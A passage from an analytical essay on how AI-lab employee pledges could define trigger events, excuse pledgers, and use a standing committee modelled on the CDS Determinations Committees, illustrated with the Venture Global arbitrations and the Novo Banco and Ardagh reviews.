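Each ruling discussed so far involved a single contract. Seven customers brought claims against the American company Venture Global over one delay, and separate tribunals judged the same conduct.

Venture Global had agreed to sell liquefied natural gas from its Calcasieu Pass plant in Louisiana under long-term contracts, with deliveries to start once it declared the plant commercially operational. According to Mondaq's *Venture Global v Galp*, the plant loaded its first cargo in March 2022, just after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised gas prices, but Venture Global did not make the declaration until April 2025. In the meantime it reportedly sold some 400 cargoes to other buyers at market prices, well above the long-term contract prices. The long-term customers accused it of profiteering. Venture Global blamed faulty power equipment for the delay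 and said it was free to sell cargoes produced while it was still testing the plant.

| Customer | Outcome by October 2026 | Reported ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Venture Global won in August 2025 | The tribunal rejected Shell's claim |
| BP | BP won in October 2025 | Venture Global declared the plant operational too late and did not act as a "reasonable and prudent operator" |
| Repsol | Venture Global won in January 2026 | Venture Global did act as a "reasonable and prudent operator" |
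| Galp | Galp won in October 2026 | Venture Global declared the plant operational too late; one of the three arbitrators dissented |
| Sinopec and Edison | Settled | None |
| Orlen | Pending | None |

Venture Global mainly argued that its duty to deliver had not yet begun, rather than that an outside event had stopped it from delivering. It also sent its customers a force majeure notice that extended the start date because of unreliable equipment, which they disputed, according to S&P Global. The reported rulings concern the date of the declaration and Venture Global's conduct as an operator, and the published accounts mention no ruling on the notice. According to Mondaq's article, a breakdown at a seller's own plant is a weak ground for force majeure because the other side will ask whether a prudent operator would have prevented it.

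Tribunals reached opposite results over the same delay at the same plant, and the BP and Repsol tribunals did so even under a standard with the same name. Argus Media's *Venture Global confident about other arbitration cases* (2025) describes the contracts as similar. Mondaq's *Update On LNG Commissioning Disputes* says they derive from industry standard forms, but that nobody outside the cases knows whether the terms are identical. According to the National Law Review's *Venture Global Update*, differences in the terms probably explain the results. Venture Global complained that the BP award contradicted findings in the Shell case, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *bp wins arbitration dispute against Venture Global LNG*.

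The tribunals may also have seen different evidence. Shell asked a New York court to set aside the award against it, claiming that Venture Global had withheld documents about why it postponed the start. Insurance Journal's *Judge Rejects Shell’s Bid to Overturn Arbitration Award With Venture Global* (2026) reports that Justice Joel Cohen called the claim that Venture Global's lawyers had misled the tribunal "pure speculation" and said that courts owe arbitrators "substantial deference". BP had won its case by then, but it was not the court's job to make the awards consistent.

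Shell gets nothing and BP claims at least $3.7 billion. Companies can live with different results because neither result changes what the other company has to do. Different results would not work for pledgers, who need a single answer on whether the trigger has occurred.

The dispute also shows the risk of triggers that depend on a company's own announcement. If a pledge applies only once a lab declares a "general release", the lab could sell access to a "research preview" for years without triggering the pledge. Mondaq's article on the Galp award advises gas buyers to insist on a defined test that an independent engineer certifies, with a final date after which they can claim damages or leave the contract. A pledge could define a release as access for more than a stated number of outside users, whatever the lab calls it.

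### A pledger who cannot act

Suppose a pledge requires its signers to stop capabilities work for three months but allows them to do safety work instead, as in the May proposal on LessWrong. It excuses a pledger who cannot act because of illness, dismissal or the likely loss of a visa, provided that she did not cause the problem, could not avoid it by reasonable efforts and gave notice within seven days. An engineer on an H-1B visa signs the pledge. A year later, the decider finds that the trigger event occurred. The engineer's manager warns that the lab will dismiss anyone who stops work, which means she could lose her visa.

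The visa is on the list, so she passes the first step. She could have foreseen the problem when she signed, and foreseeability counted against Kel Kim, but a drafter who names visas has accepted that risk on behalf of the other pledgers. The threat of dismissal comes from her manager and is outside her control.

The word "prevents" is harder to apply, because she is physically able to stop work. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, British and American courts refused to release companies whose ships had to take the longer and costlier route round Africa, according to Mondaq's article. Almost anyone can stop working if they accept the consequences, so hardly any pledger would qualify under an equally strict reading. The drafter should instead write that the excuse applies if a pledger would probably lose her right to stay in the country by stopping work.

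The decider then has to ask whether she would have stopped work if she had been a citizen. If she had already told colleagues that she had changed her mind, the reasoning in *Classic* would deny her the excuse. But proving this would mean collecting evidence of each pledger's private conversations in the week when everyone needs to know who is stopping. Males's argument for a simple test is strong here. The pledge could treat proof of the visa and the manager's warning as enough, even though this would also excuse a few people who would not have stopped anyway.

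Reasonable efforts matter most in this example. Since the pledge allows safety work, she should first ask for a transfer, which might let her honor the pledge without losing her job. If the pledge had required only a walkout, *RTI* suggests that she would not have to offer safety work as a substitute. A drafter who wants excused pledgers to do something smaller, such as refusing overtime on a new model, has to write that into the pledge.

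If her manager refuses the transfer, she sends a confidential notice within the seven days and is excused only while the danger lasts. If she receives a green card in the second month, she stops work for the remaining time.

The pledge needs different wording for illness and dismissal. A pledger in hospital has already stopped work, so she needs an excuse only if the pledge also requires her to do something, such as join a public walkout. A dismissed pledger can no longer withhold work from her old lab, but a rival might offer her a job building models. The pledge should state whether dismissal ends her promise or whether she must turn that job down until the three months are over.

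The width of the excuse affects both who signs and who acts. Imagine that 500 employees of a lab are interested in a pledge and that a stoppage needs 250 of them to have much effect:

| Excuse | Sign | Claim the excuse | Stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious personal hardship" | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Only if stopping work is physically impossible | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Listed causes, with safety work as the first resort | 420 | 90 | 330 |

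These figures are invented, but a real pledge would face the same pressures. Most people with a mortgage, children or a visa can truthfully claim hardship. Each person who drops out makes the stoppage riskier for those who remain, so more of them look for an excuse. The strict version avoids this but deters people who cannot afford to lose their jobs. The loose version also misleads staff at other labs, who would see a tally of 500 and might stop work because of it. The pledge's organizers could ask signers whether they already expect to need an excuse, and leave those who do out of the count.

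### A lab that acts under orders

The lab promised the pledgers nothing, so it needs no excuse. In a pledge, a clause similar to force majeure would instead define the trigger event by excluding anything a government or court forced the lab to do.

Suppose a pledge is triggered if a lab releases a major model before finishing two weeks of bioweapon testing, but excludes releases compelled by "a binding order of a government or court". A defence agency then orders the lab to deliver its newest model within three days, and the lab complies.

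The decider would first need to confirm that the government issued an order. A call from an official who hints at lost contracts is pressure, not an order, and after *Kel Kim* a drafter should not expect the phrase "or similar government action" to settle whether the exception covers such a call. The decider would also check that the lab had not asked for the order, since the exception should cover only acts outside the lab's control.

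Causation could decide the case. If the lab had already scheduled a three-day test before the agency contacted it, the order made no difference and, as in *Classic*, the exception would not apply. But a lab that shortened its test two days before a formal order, while the agency was already drafting it, could still argue that the agency's intervention caused the change. Phillips postponed its auction before the decisive order, and the court accepted that the pandemic and the tightening restrictions had forced its decision.

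The decider must next consider whether the lab made reasonable efforts, such as asking for more time, challenging the order in court or continuing to test after delivery. The pledge should list the efforts expected of the lab, because deciders left to judge what is "reasonable" may disagree, as the Venture Global tribunals did. If the lab also released the model to the public without being ordered to, that release would still be a trigger event.

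Finally, the lab would have to disclose the order within a set time. Secrecy rules might forbid this, so the pledge needs a rule for what the decider should conclude from silence. Counting silence against the lab would again risk a false trigger, but if the decider presumes that a secret order exists, any lab can avoid the trigger by saying nothing.

Whether to include an exception for government orders depends on what the pledge is for. If pledgers want to deter executives from cutting corners, it makes little sense to stop work over a decision that the executives did not make. If they want to keep an untested model out of use, the exception defeats that purpose, because the model is just as dangerous when a government orders its delivery. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" objected to what the Pentagon wanted to do with their companies' models. If they had made a pledge, an exception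 for government orders would have excluded the event they feared. A drafter could compromise by having a voluntary release trigger the full stoppage and a compelled release trigger a narrower action, such as refusing to work on that delivery.

Court orders can also bind the pledgers. If the pledge lists court orders among the personal excuses, a lab that obtains an injunction against the stoppage could release everyone at once. If the pledge doesn't list them, people will have promised to defy a court. The pledge could excuse only the people whom an order binds, and only until the order expires or a higher court lifts it.

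## Choosing who decides: a standing committee whose finding binds everyone

A judge decided whether Akorn had suffered a material adverse effect, and separate tribunals judged Venture Global's conduct one customer at a time. Neither arrangement would suit pledgers, who need a single answer quickly. Traders of credit default swaps (CDS) had the same need, and in 2009 the industry set up standing committees whose findings bind everyone who trades on the standard terms.

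### Notices, disputes and broken chains

Until then, each CDS buyer had to claim its own payout. After a default, it sent the seller one notice naming the credit event, another citing public information that confirmed it, and a third listing the bonds it would hand over. The seller then paid full face value for the bonds, which were by then worth a fraction of that. The seller owed nothing without valid notices, and a firm with many counterparties had many chances to get a notice wrong. The law firm Linklaters describes this system in *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), its independent review for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body.

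A seller could also deny that a credit event had happened. Suppose a bank sold a pension fund $10 million of protection on an airline and bought the same amount from a hedge fund. The airline gets into financial trouble, the pension fund serves its notices, and the bank pays $10 million for the bonds, expecting to pass them to the hedge fund for the same price. If the hedge fund disputes the event, the bank holds bonds worth perhaps $3 million and is short $7 million until the dispute is settled, and it may fail to pay others in the meantime. Linklaters warns that one such dispute could disrupt a whole chain of contracts.

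Many buyers owned none of the airline's bonds, since CDS buyers don't need to have lent the company anything. After a default, they all tried to buy the cheapest bond, which raised its price and reduced the value of their protection. A committee can now order an auction that sets one price for the bonds, and sellers pay the difference between face value and that price in cash. If the auction price is 30% of face value, the pension fund receives $7 million.

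Most CDS now go through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and guarantees payment to both. Scott O'Malia, ISDA's chief executive, argues that clearing would be impossible without an industry-wide finding. A clearing house has to pay out on one side exactly when it can collect on the other.

A pledge that leaves each signer to judge the event for herself would recreate the system from before 2009.

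### From question to finding

There are five Determinations Committees (DCs), each covering one region: the Americas; Europe, the Middle East and Africa; Japan; the rest of Asia; and Australia and New Zealand. Any party to a CDS on the standard terms, or any clearing house that handles such contracts, can submit a question. It goes to a secretary, who runs the process without a vote and normally publishes the question on the committees' website.

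Firms have been able to ask questions anonymously since October 2009, according to the list of rule changes in the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* (2025). Most questions are now anonymous. A firm that asks openly reveals something about its trading position, and a bank might offend a client by asking whether the client has defaulted.

The asker has to describe the issue in reasonable detail and supply public information that confirms some of the relevant facts. This is a low bar. In May 2023 someone asked whether Credit Suisse Group had suffered a bankruptcy credit event and attached more than a thousand pages. The asker did not identify the facts that would show the bank was insolvent, so the committee had to look for them. Linklaters recommended a checklist on which the asker would cite a document and page for each element of the alleged event. An event also generally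 counts only if it happened no more than 60 days before the question.

At least one voting member must agree to take up the question, or two if the asker is anonymous. The secretary does not reveal which members agreed. Under the wording that the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2026) proposed, members have until 5 p.m. on the second business day after the secretary notifies them to accept a question, and one that too few have accepted by then counts as rejected. This step filters out questions that matter to only a few firms. Buyers whose question is rejected can still serve notices in the old way.

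A committee has up to ten dealers (the banks that trade CDS with clients) and up to five non-dealers, such as hedge funds and asset managers. Dealer seats broadly go to the banks that trade the most. Non-dealers qualify by size, for example by managing at least $1 billion. Clearing houses attend without a vote. The seats belong to the firms, which always send lawyers.

These lawyers establish the facts, interpret the standard definitions and apply them. They are not bound by earlier findings but tend to follow them. The rules require them only to act in a "commercially reasonable manner" and set no standard of proof. Linklaters thought the rules should expressly adopt the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", because members should not choose their own standard.

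Some firms send the committee written arguments for a particular answer, which some members read and others refuse to read. Linklaters considered it unfair to read one side's case without giving the other side a chance to reply, and recommended publishing every submission and allowing a short period for responses. A pledge could use the same rule to let the lab argue that the trigger event has not occurred, without requiring the lab to join the pledge or even acknowledge it.

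Every voting member must take part in a binding vote unless it, or a company in its group, is the reference entity. A credit event finding needs 80% of the votes cast. If neither answer reaches 80%, the question goes to three independent experts, who consider written and oral arguments. Their decision binds the market just as a committee's does. By April 2024, questions had gone to experts four times.

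The secretary publishes the result, and it applies to every contract on the standard terms, whether the answer is yes or no. Nobody has to send a notice. But a dismissal binds no one. In August 2017 the Asian committee dismissed a question about the commodities trader Noble Group, and market participants tried to settle their contracts through notices instead. The committee then had to decide whether those notices could be valid.

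Linklaters proposed another answer, "not proven", for cases in which the evidence supports neither yes nor no. It would bind everyone until somebody produced better evidence. Pledgers would need something similar, because if a decider dropped a question, some pledgers would treat that as a no and others as permission to make up their own minds.

### What an 80% threshold requires

The threshold is 80% of the votes, so the number needed depends on how many members vote. It is 12 when 15 members vote and nine when 11 do, because 80% of 11 is 8.8, which rounds up.

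| Members voting | Votes needed | Votes that can block a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 4 |
| 14 | 12 | 3 |
| 12 | 10 | 3 |
| 11 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

For some time, the committees have had fewer members than the rules allow. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* on the rule changes of October 2020 lists fourteen firms, nine of them dealers. Even if all nine dealers had agreed on a credit event, they would have needed the votes of three of the five non-dealers. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers and three non-dealers for most regions, so the dealers need only one non-dealer to reach nine votes. Losing two non-dealers and one dealer therefore gave the dealers more power, although the threshold did not change.

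An 80% rule also leaves many questions undecided when the evidence is contested. If 11 members each have an 80% chance of voting yes, independently of one another, at least nine of them will vote yes about 62% of the time, while a simple majority will do so about 99% of the time. Real committee members talk before they vote and usually agree, so they fall short far less often. But the threshold still needs a second stage, because a pledge that treated anything less than 80% as a no would turn many of these split votes into missed triggers.

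Another problem with a pledge committee drawn from the labs' own staff is that one lab's members could block a finding about their own employer. If 15 seats followed signatures on the July letter, as dealers' seats follow trading volume, roughly seven would go to Anthropic, five to OpenAI and three to Google, and either the Anthropic or the OpenAI members could block a finding alone. If each lab had five seats instead, any of the three groups could. With that equal split, lowering the threshold to two thirds would prevent this, because a finding would need ten votes and a block would need six.

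### Speed, fear and cost

The committees answered 142 questions in the five years before the Linklaters review. They answered about 20% within seven days and about 57% within 30 days. Around 60 questions took longer, some of them several months. These figures include questions about company reorganizations as well as defaults, so they do not measure how quickly a committee settles a disputed credit event. Linklaters pointed out that several months is still fast compared with courts and arbitrators.

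Part of the delay comes from vague questions. The committees have no duty to investigate, but members often look for missing facts, sometimes by asking the company concerned. They may adjourn repeatedly while they wait, and traders complained that nobody told them why. Linklaters wanted to leave the research to market participants, which would also reduce the committees' workload.

Members' fear of lawsuits and regulatory investigations may also slow decisions. Several people told Linklaters that this fear had made members cautious about drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence. Members were also reportedly reluctant to vote with the minority, because others had accused past dissenters of voting for their own profit. Linklaters had no reason to think that fear had changed any outcome, but it thought the wish for unanimity lengthened difficult cases. It also found broad agreement that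 the committees usually get the answer right, though nine of the organizations it consulted were committee members and would be expected to think so.

Fewer firms now want to serve, and several dealers have left. The work takes up lawyers' time at short notice, and firms have to keep those lawyers apart from their traders to manage conflicts of interest. The dealers on the committees also pay the running costs, while the whole market benefits. None of the members Linklaters interviewed called the money a major obstacle, but everyone who discussed the arrangement with Linklaters considered it unfair, even though dealers can profit from the auctions.

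Linklaters suggested a small charge on each CDS trade, or contributions from more dealers. One investment firm objected that dealers should keep paying, because they hold most of the matched positions that a single finding protects. Linklaters answered that everyone gains when contracts settle reliably.

### What has changed since the review

When ISDA consulted the market on the recommendations, respondents broadly supported a separate governance body, more openness about decisions and up to three independent committee members, according to BCG Expand's *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation* (2024). The governance body came first. The committees wrote their own rules until July 2025, when they voted to hand this power to a new Governance Committee. It must consult the market for at least 30 days before voting on a rule change, and it may not take part in deciding whether a credit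 event has occurred.

The same firms dominate both bodies. Eight of the 11 firms with a vote on most DCs are also on the member list that the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) published with its resolutions of 7 July. The separation is between people, so a firm on both bodies cannot send its main DC representative to the Governance Committee. That committee's members come from trading, risk and management roles and are supposed to think about the market as a whole.

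The split soon caused a practical problem. A DC in the middle of a case could no longer adjust a rule that did not fit the facts, and the Governance Committee was too slow to do it. Minutes of the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) from 12 February describe this as a "gap". The DCs responded with one of three draft changes to the rules:

- **Changes during a live case.** A DC could amend a rule for the question in front of it and for no other. It would need an 80% vote that the change is within its limited powers, normally a week of public comment, and another 80% vote to adopt it.
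- **Automatic acceptance.** A DC would have to consider certain questions about widely traded companies without waiting for a member to agree. Since 2012 this has been the rule only when a clearing house asks about a company whose CDS it clears.
- **Detailed reasons.** After answering a question, a DC would try to publish the main factors behind its answer. The statement would not say who held which view, and it would include dissenting views only if the voting members unanimously agreed.

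The first draft could undo much of the separation because it covers not only procedural matters but also anything whose resolution would be "in the general interest of the market", a phrase a committee could apply to almost any change. The February minutes also record a concern about automatic acceptance. Accepting and publishing a question could move prices, which would tempt traders to submit questions for the wrong reasons. Some DC members also thought that a proposed list of 1,000 companies per region was too broad.

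The third draft addresses a common complaint that DCs do not always explain their decisions. They have published statements after their meetings since 2012, but some rejections still come without reasons. One member told Linklaters that detailed reasons would give critics a "road map". Linklaters replied that the committees should be open to that criticism, and that a committee able to reach a decision should be able to explain it.

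On 27 April the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) approved all three drafts for public consultation, a step before adoption, with comments due by 30 May. In late October the website of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees still listed them as drafts with that deadline, and the Governance Committee has not publicly announced adopting any of them. Its July resolutions dealt with other matters, including an instruction to draft a rule on confidential information.

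In June 2026 the Governance Committee and ISDA also selected S&P Global Market Intelligence as the new administrator to run the process. DC Administration Services had been secretary since 2018, according to ISDA's invitation to bid for the role. *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global As DC* (2026), reprinted by Mondo Visione, lists among the agreed changes a move towards a "non-market-participant decision-making body", which would eventually replace the firms that trade CDS in deciding when CDS pay out.

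### A standing committee for a pledge

Pledgers could easily copy the standing body. They would name the members and a few substitutes when the pledge opens for signature, before anyone knows which lab will be accused of what. If they waited until a rumour was spreading, every nomination would look like an attempt to decide the outcome. They should stagger the terms and make someone responsible for filling vacancies, since even a committee of large banks has struggled to keep its seats filled.

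The procedure for submitting questions would also work for a pledge. A pledger could submit a question anonymously through a secretary, who would check that she has signed the pledge and keep her name from her employer. Requiring one or two committee members to accept the question would prevent a single angry colleague from putting a whole lab on alert. The form should ask her to name the clause of the pledge and the facts that she thinks satisfy it, to avoid submissions like the thousand pages on Credit Suisse.

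Drafters also need a rule for repeated questions. Mondaq's *Restructuring Credit Event After Ardagh* recounts that a group of CDS buyers went back to the European committee after several company announcements during the packaging company Ardagh's 2025 restructuring. Those buyers could profit from early timing. Pledgers might return out of worry, so the pledge could require each new question to include a new fact.

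The CDS rules set a deadline for accepting a question, but a committee can then adjourn for months, so a pledge also needs a deadline for the answer. It could give its committee two days to accept a question and 14 to answer it. An unanswered question would then pass automatically to a smaller panel. The time of the announcement matters too. Governance Committee members discussed releasing important findings at least an hour after markets close, so that traders can read them before they trade again. A pledge committee could publish on Friday evenings, giving everyone at every lab the weekend to read the finding before deciding what to do on Monday.

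For one finding to bind everyone, the pledge has to say that signers accept the committee's answer even if they disagree with it. It should also say what happens until the committee reaches a finding. Buyers of credit default swaps can fall back on notices if a committee rejects their question, but a pledge has no safe equivalent. The simplest rule is that nobody has to stop work until there is a finding, though signers remain free to resign or protest individually.

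The committee that decides whether a trigger event has occurred should not also write the rules. Suppose the pledge defines a major model by the computing power used to train it, and a lab releases a model just below the limit. A committee that can rewrite the definition could lower the limit that week and announce a trigger event, and the signers would then stop work over something they never agreed to. A separate group could change definitions, but only after consulting all signers and only for future events. The committee would still need to be able to extend a deadline or replace a member who falls ill during a live case. The pledge should list those powers instead of giving the committee a broad power to act in the general interest.

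### What the CDS market provides

Other parts of the system depend on money. Dealers lend their lawyers and pay the bills because they would lose far more if contracts meant to offset each other had different outcomes. Pledgers earn nothing from a finding, but they could pay a small annual fee while they are still employed, and the fund could keep a few outside lawyers on retainer. Raising money after the event would be much harder, when the stoppage was about to begin.

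Fear of litigation would also affect a pledge differently. In a CDS dispute, either side may threaten to sue the committee, since a finding that the trigger occurred costs sellers money and a finding that it didn't costs buyers money. A lab might sue a pledge committee for finding that the trigger occurred, but would have no reason to sue over the opposite finding. This would push the committee towards missing triggers, especially if its members were volunteers without a bank's legal department behind them. Linklaters expected independent lawyers to worry less about being sued, because their professional insurance covers it. A pledge could likewise appoint insured professionals, or buy insurance for committee members before it opens for signature.

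The DCs' practice would be the hardest thing for a pledge committee to replace. The five DCs answered about 28 questions a year between them, mostly of the same few kinds, so their lawyers know the definitions well and have old findings to follow. A pledge committee might wait years for its first question and then have two weeks to answer it, with no precedents. It could prepare by answering a few hypothetical questions each year and publishing its reasons. Pledgers would then learn how the committee reads the pledge before their jobs depended on it, and anyone who disliked the answers could ask for clearer wording or withdraw.

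## Settling a split: what happened when the committee could not agree

When neither "yes" nor "no" gets 80% of a Determinations Committee's votes, the question goes to external review, where three outside experts decide it. The first review concerned the Mexican cement maker Cemex. Reviews are rare. In late 2025 three barristers ruled on the packaging company Ardagh, the first such decision in almost a decade according to Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions*. A pledge committee might split more often, because pledgers would mostly ask it about events that the pledge's wording does not clearly cover.

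### Three reviewers and two answers

ISDA's *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) replaced the earlier rules for these reviews. Each region has a pool of possible reviewers. Any ISDA member can nominate one, and the committee confirms nominees by majority vote. They are senior barristers, judges, or people with at least ten years in a senior legal, commercial or academic post and experience in a field such as insolvency. Anyone who worked for a committee member in the three years before nomination is ineligible.

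After a vote fails, pool members have one business day to disclose conflicts of interest. The committee can then choose three reviewers unanimously. If it can't agree, members can exclude candidates with an 80% vote, and the secretary draws the panel at random from those who remain. This means neither side of a split committee can choose the panel alone.

Committee members on each side appoint and pay advocates. Any ISDA member can also submit a brief of up to 20 double-spaced pages, due seven business days after the referral. If all three reviewers want oral argument, each side gets an hour. The decision is due five business days after the briefs, so a review should take 12 business days. The committee can change this timetable with an 80% vote.

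Each reviewer must choose one of the two positions as the "better answer" and cannot write a different one. Two votes out of three are enough, however the committee voted earlier, so two reviewers could find that a credit event occurred after 11 of 15 committee members had voted no. The panel publishes its reasons, including any dissent, and its answer takes effect without another committee vote. If the panel misses the deadline, a new panel restarts the review.

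Pledgers might not want two of the three reviewers to be able to order a stoppage that most of the committee had rejected. If they fear false triggers more than missed ones, they could require all three to agree before overturning a majority for "no". They should also tell the reviewers what to answer when the evidence is evenly balanced, because reviewers who must choose yes or no cannot answer "not proven".

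### Novo Banco and the missing word

In August 2014 Portugal's central bank split Banco Espírito Santo into a "bad bank", which kept the old name, and a "good bank", Novo Banco, which took over many of its bonds. On 29 December 2015 the central bank moved five of those bonds back to the bad bank and announced plans to liquidate it. Some bondholders had bought CDS protection on Novo Banco that covered certain kinds of government intervention. The European committee voted 11–4 that no credit event had occurred, one short of the 12 votes it needed.

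The definition had four parts: cuts or delays in payment; any "expropriation, transfer or other event" that forced a change in who owned the bond; any mandatory "cancellation, conversion or exchange" of the bond; and a catch-all for events with "an analogous effect". The central bank had changed who owed the money, not who owned the bonds. Supporters of "yes" argued that the bank could have achieved the same result by swapping the old bonds for new ones, so the transfer of the debt was analogous to an exchange.

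Beltrami, Hapgood and Rix (2016), in *Novo Banco External Review*, unanimously answered no, three days after hearing oral argument. The obvious word for what had happened was "transfer", which the drafter had used for changes of owner but left out of the next part, on cancellation, conversion and exchange. The panel inferred that the omission was deliberate. It called "analogous" a "somewhat slippery word" and read it narrowly, because a broad reading would have made the detailed list pointless. It thought the catch-all was meant for a small number of events that have the same effect as a listed one but miss the definition on a technicality. The New York judges in *Kel Kim* had read "other similar causes" in much the same way.

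Clifford Chance's *Credit Default Swaps, Governmental Intervention and the ISDA Determinations Committee* (2016) explains that this left hedged bondholders with protection on Novo Banco, which no longer owed them anything, and none on the bad bank, which did. But a "yes" would have been odd too, because sellers would have had to pay out on every standard Novo Banco contract although Novo Banco had not defaulted and the transfer had, at least in theory, strengthened its finances. The payouts also might not have matched the bondholders' losses, since the auction would have priced Novo Banco's debt rather than the bad bank's.

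### Ardagh: the same question for four dates

In July 2025 Ardagh, which makes glass and metal drinks containers, announced a plan to reduce its debts. The *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2025) of the Determinations Committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) sets out the terms. Holders of the secured notes, due in 2026, would receive new notes due in 2030. Holders of the unsecured notes would exchange them for 92.5% of the group's shares, and the other 7.5% would go to holders of the PIK notes, a riskier class of debt issued by another company in the group. For each set of notes, changing the amount or date of repayment required the consent of holders of 90% by value, and their consent would bind the other holders.

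By 13 August, holders of about 99% of the secured and unsecured notes had signed an agreement to support the plan, but only 82% of the PIK holders had. That month the committee voted 10–1 that no credit event had occurred. Ardagh formally asked the noteholders for their consent on 29 September and completed the restructuring on 12 November. In between, market participants asked four more times whether a restructuring credit event had occurred. According to the EMEA Determinations Committee's August *EMEA DC Meeting Statement* (2025), members assess each question on the facts at the time someone raises it, so a later question could have a different answer.

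The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees published these votes from 18 November:

| Question raised | Latest news from Ardagh | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | It had formally asked noteholders for consent | 4 | 7 |
| 27 October | Holders of more than half of each class had consented | 4 | 7 |
| 29 October | The secured and unsecured notes had reached 90%, but the PIK notes had not | 5 | 6 |
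| 5 November | The consent period had ended, with some conditions still unmet | 5 | 6 |
| 13 November | The restructuring had been completed on 12 November | 11 | 0 |

JPMorgan was the only member whose answer changed between the first four dates. By the end, everyone agreed that a credit event had happened and disagreed only about when.

A lot of money depended on the date. The unsecured notes, which were worth much less than the secured ones, became shares on 12 November. If the event had happened before then, buyers had a stronger case for including those notes in the auction, which would lower the auction price and raise their payout. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Amicus Brief Submitted by ISDA Member in Support of "No" Position* accused some supporters of "yes" of wanting an earlier date for this reason. Jones Day, which represented the "yes" side, put the number of affected contracts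 at about 1,100, with a total face value of more than $3.5 billion.

### What counts as agreed

The definition covers a change in repayment terms that is "agreed between" the company and enough holders "to bind all holders". It separately covers a change that "occurs" in a form that binds them all. Nearly all the noteholders had promised their support by September, so the dispute was about whether a promise to support a restructuring counts as an agreement to restructure.

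The seven members who voted no in October set out their case in Linklaters and Kleinberg Kaplan's *Written Materials in Support of the “No” Position* (2025). Linklaters, which acted for six of the seven, had written the independent review of the committees a year earlier. The members argued that the holders had only promised to take part in a later deal, which Ardagh probably did not accept until about 12 November. They added that any earlier agreement depended on conditions such as an antitrust waiting period and a solution for the PIK notes. Counting a conditional agreement as a credit event could force sellers to pay out over a restructuring that never happened. It could also underpay buyers, because bond prices do not show the full loss until a restructuring is certain.

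They accepted that mere formalities could be ignored. They also cited earlier findings, including a 2016 finding on the Norwegian paper company Norske Skog. Its noteholders were bound by an agreement on 6 April, but the committee dated the event to 12 April, when the last condition was met. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer took the stricter view that an agreement does not bind all holders until every condition has been met.

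The "yes" side argued that the event was complete on 29 September. It relied on the formal request for consents and the support that more than 90% of the secured and unsecured noteholders had already promised, according to *External Review Panel Confirms Restructuring Credit Event for Ardagh Packaging Finance Plc* by South Square, the chambers whose barristers argued the case.

On 15 December the three reviewers unanimously answered yes for 7 October, and therefore for the later dates too. The External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025) rejects part of the "yes" side's argument, which was that the holders who signed only needed the power to bind the others. The reviewers held that all holders must actually be bound, because the other parts of the definition require it.

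But they found that all the holders were bound by 29 September. Under English law, people who sign a contract are bound by it even if conditions must be met before anyone performs it. The few who had not signed were also bound, because under the original terms of their notes a 90% majority could bind them.

The reviewers saw no basis in the definition for separating formalities from serious conditions. The advocate for "no" had described the difference in several ways, and the reviewers said that a test "which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive". The committee had not known which of Ardagh's conditions were still unmet. Waiting until all of them were met would have made the word "agreed" almost redundant, since the definition already covered changes that had occurred.

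This means a credit event can happen even if the restructuring later collapses. The reviewers accepted this and compared it to the definition of bankruptcy, under which a petition to wind up a company counts once 30 days pass without a dismissal, even if a court dismisses it the next day.

The panel also had to explain why the event had not already happened in August, when support among secured and unsecured noteholders was just as high. It held that the August plan was a single deal that also needed 90% of the PIK notes, whereas the September announcement let each class go ahead separately. Linklaters and Kleinberg Kaplan had read the September announcement as confirming that the deal would go through as a whole or not at all. The full consent documents were not public, so the panel had to rely on Ardagh's summary of them.

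The committee's earlier findings did not help the panel because the published information about them was "skeletal". A pledge committee that wants later reviewers to follow its findings would have to publish the facts and reasoning behind them.

### Five months from question to auction

The EMEA Determinations Committee (2025) first split over the 7 October question on 21 October, and the panel answered it eight weeks later. Finding reviewers took the first two weeks. Stephen Robins, one of the three barristers chosen, was not in the pool until members of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees added him and appointed him in the same set of votes.

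Meanwhile, new questions were arriving, and the rules barred the committee from discussing them while a related question was under review. According to the log of the EMEA Determinations Committee, members concluded on 30 October that they could not take the first question back from the reviewers. The rules allowed that only if relevant new information emerged, and events in late October could not change what had been true on 7 October. On 4 November, seven of the eleven members voted to take it back anyway so that the committee could deal with all the questions together. The committee split on all four questions and sent them to the reviewers. After Ardagh completed its restructuring, the committee withdrew the questions from review and voted again, but its members still could not agree.

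On 18 November, all 11 members voted that the event had happened by 12 November, but the delay continued. They made no formal announcement because the earlier questions about its date were still open.

The date then caused a second dispute. According to The Irish Times' *Hedge funds battle over CDS of Coulson’s junk-rated Ardagh*, the hedge fund Arini, which had sold large amounts of Ardagh protection, objected to including the unsecured notes in the auction. It argued that in October the notes were already destined to become shares, and that counting them would make them "Schrödinger's Obligations", both debt and equity. Two rival funds replied that the notes were still debt when the event occurred. Bloomberg's *CDS Panel Quashes Challenge From Arini Over Ardagh’s Auction* (2026) reported on 9 January that the committee had rejected the challenge.

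But the notes no longer existed, so the committee spent much of January and February writing terms that let traders deliver what had replaced them. A trader who owed €1 million of unsecured notes would deliver 46,240 shares instead. The committee published the final terms on 2 March and the list of bidders on 5 March, almost five months after the 7 October question.

A pledge could avoid most of this. Pledgers could name the reviewers when they name the committee, and pay a separate lawyer to argue each side, since the lab may refuse to take part. The committee could ask the reviewers a single question, "Has the trigger event occurred, and if so, when?", instead of a new one after every announcement. If everyone agrees the event has happened, pledgers could stop work at once and settle the exact date later.

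### When has a lab decided to deploy?

Pledgers might promise to stop work if their lab "decides to deploy" a major model without two weeks of bioweapon testing. Like a restructuring, a model launch happens in stages:

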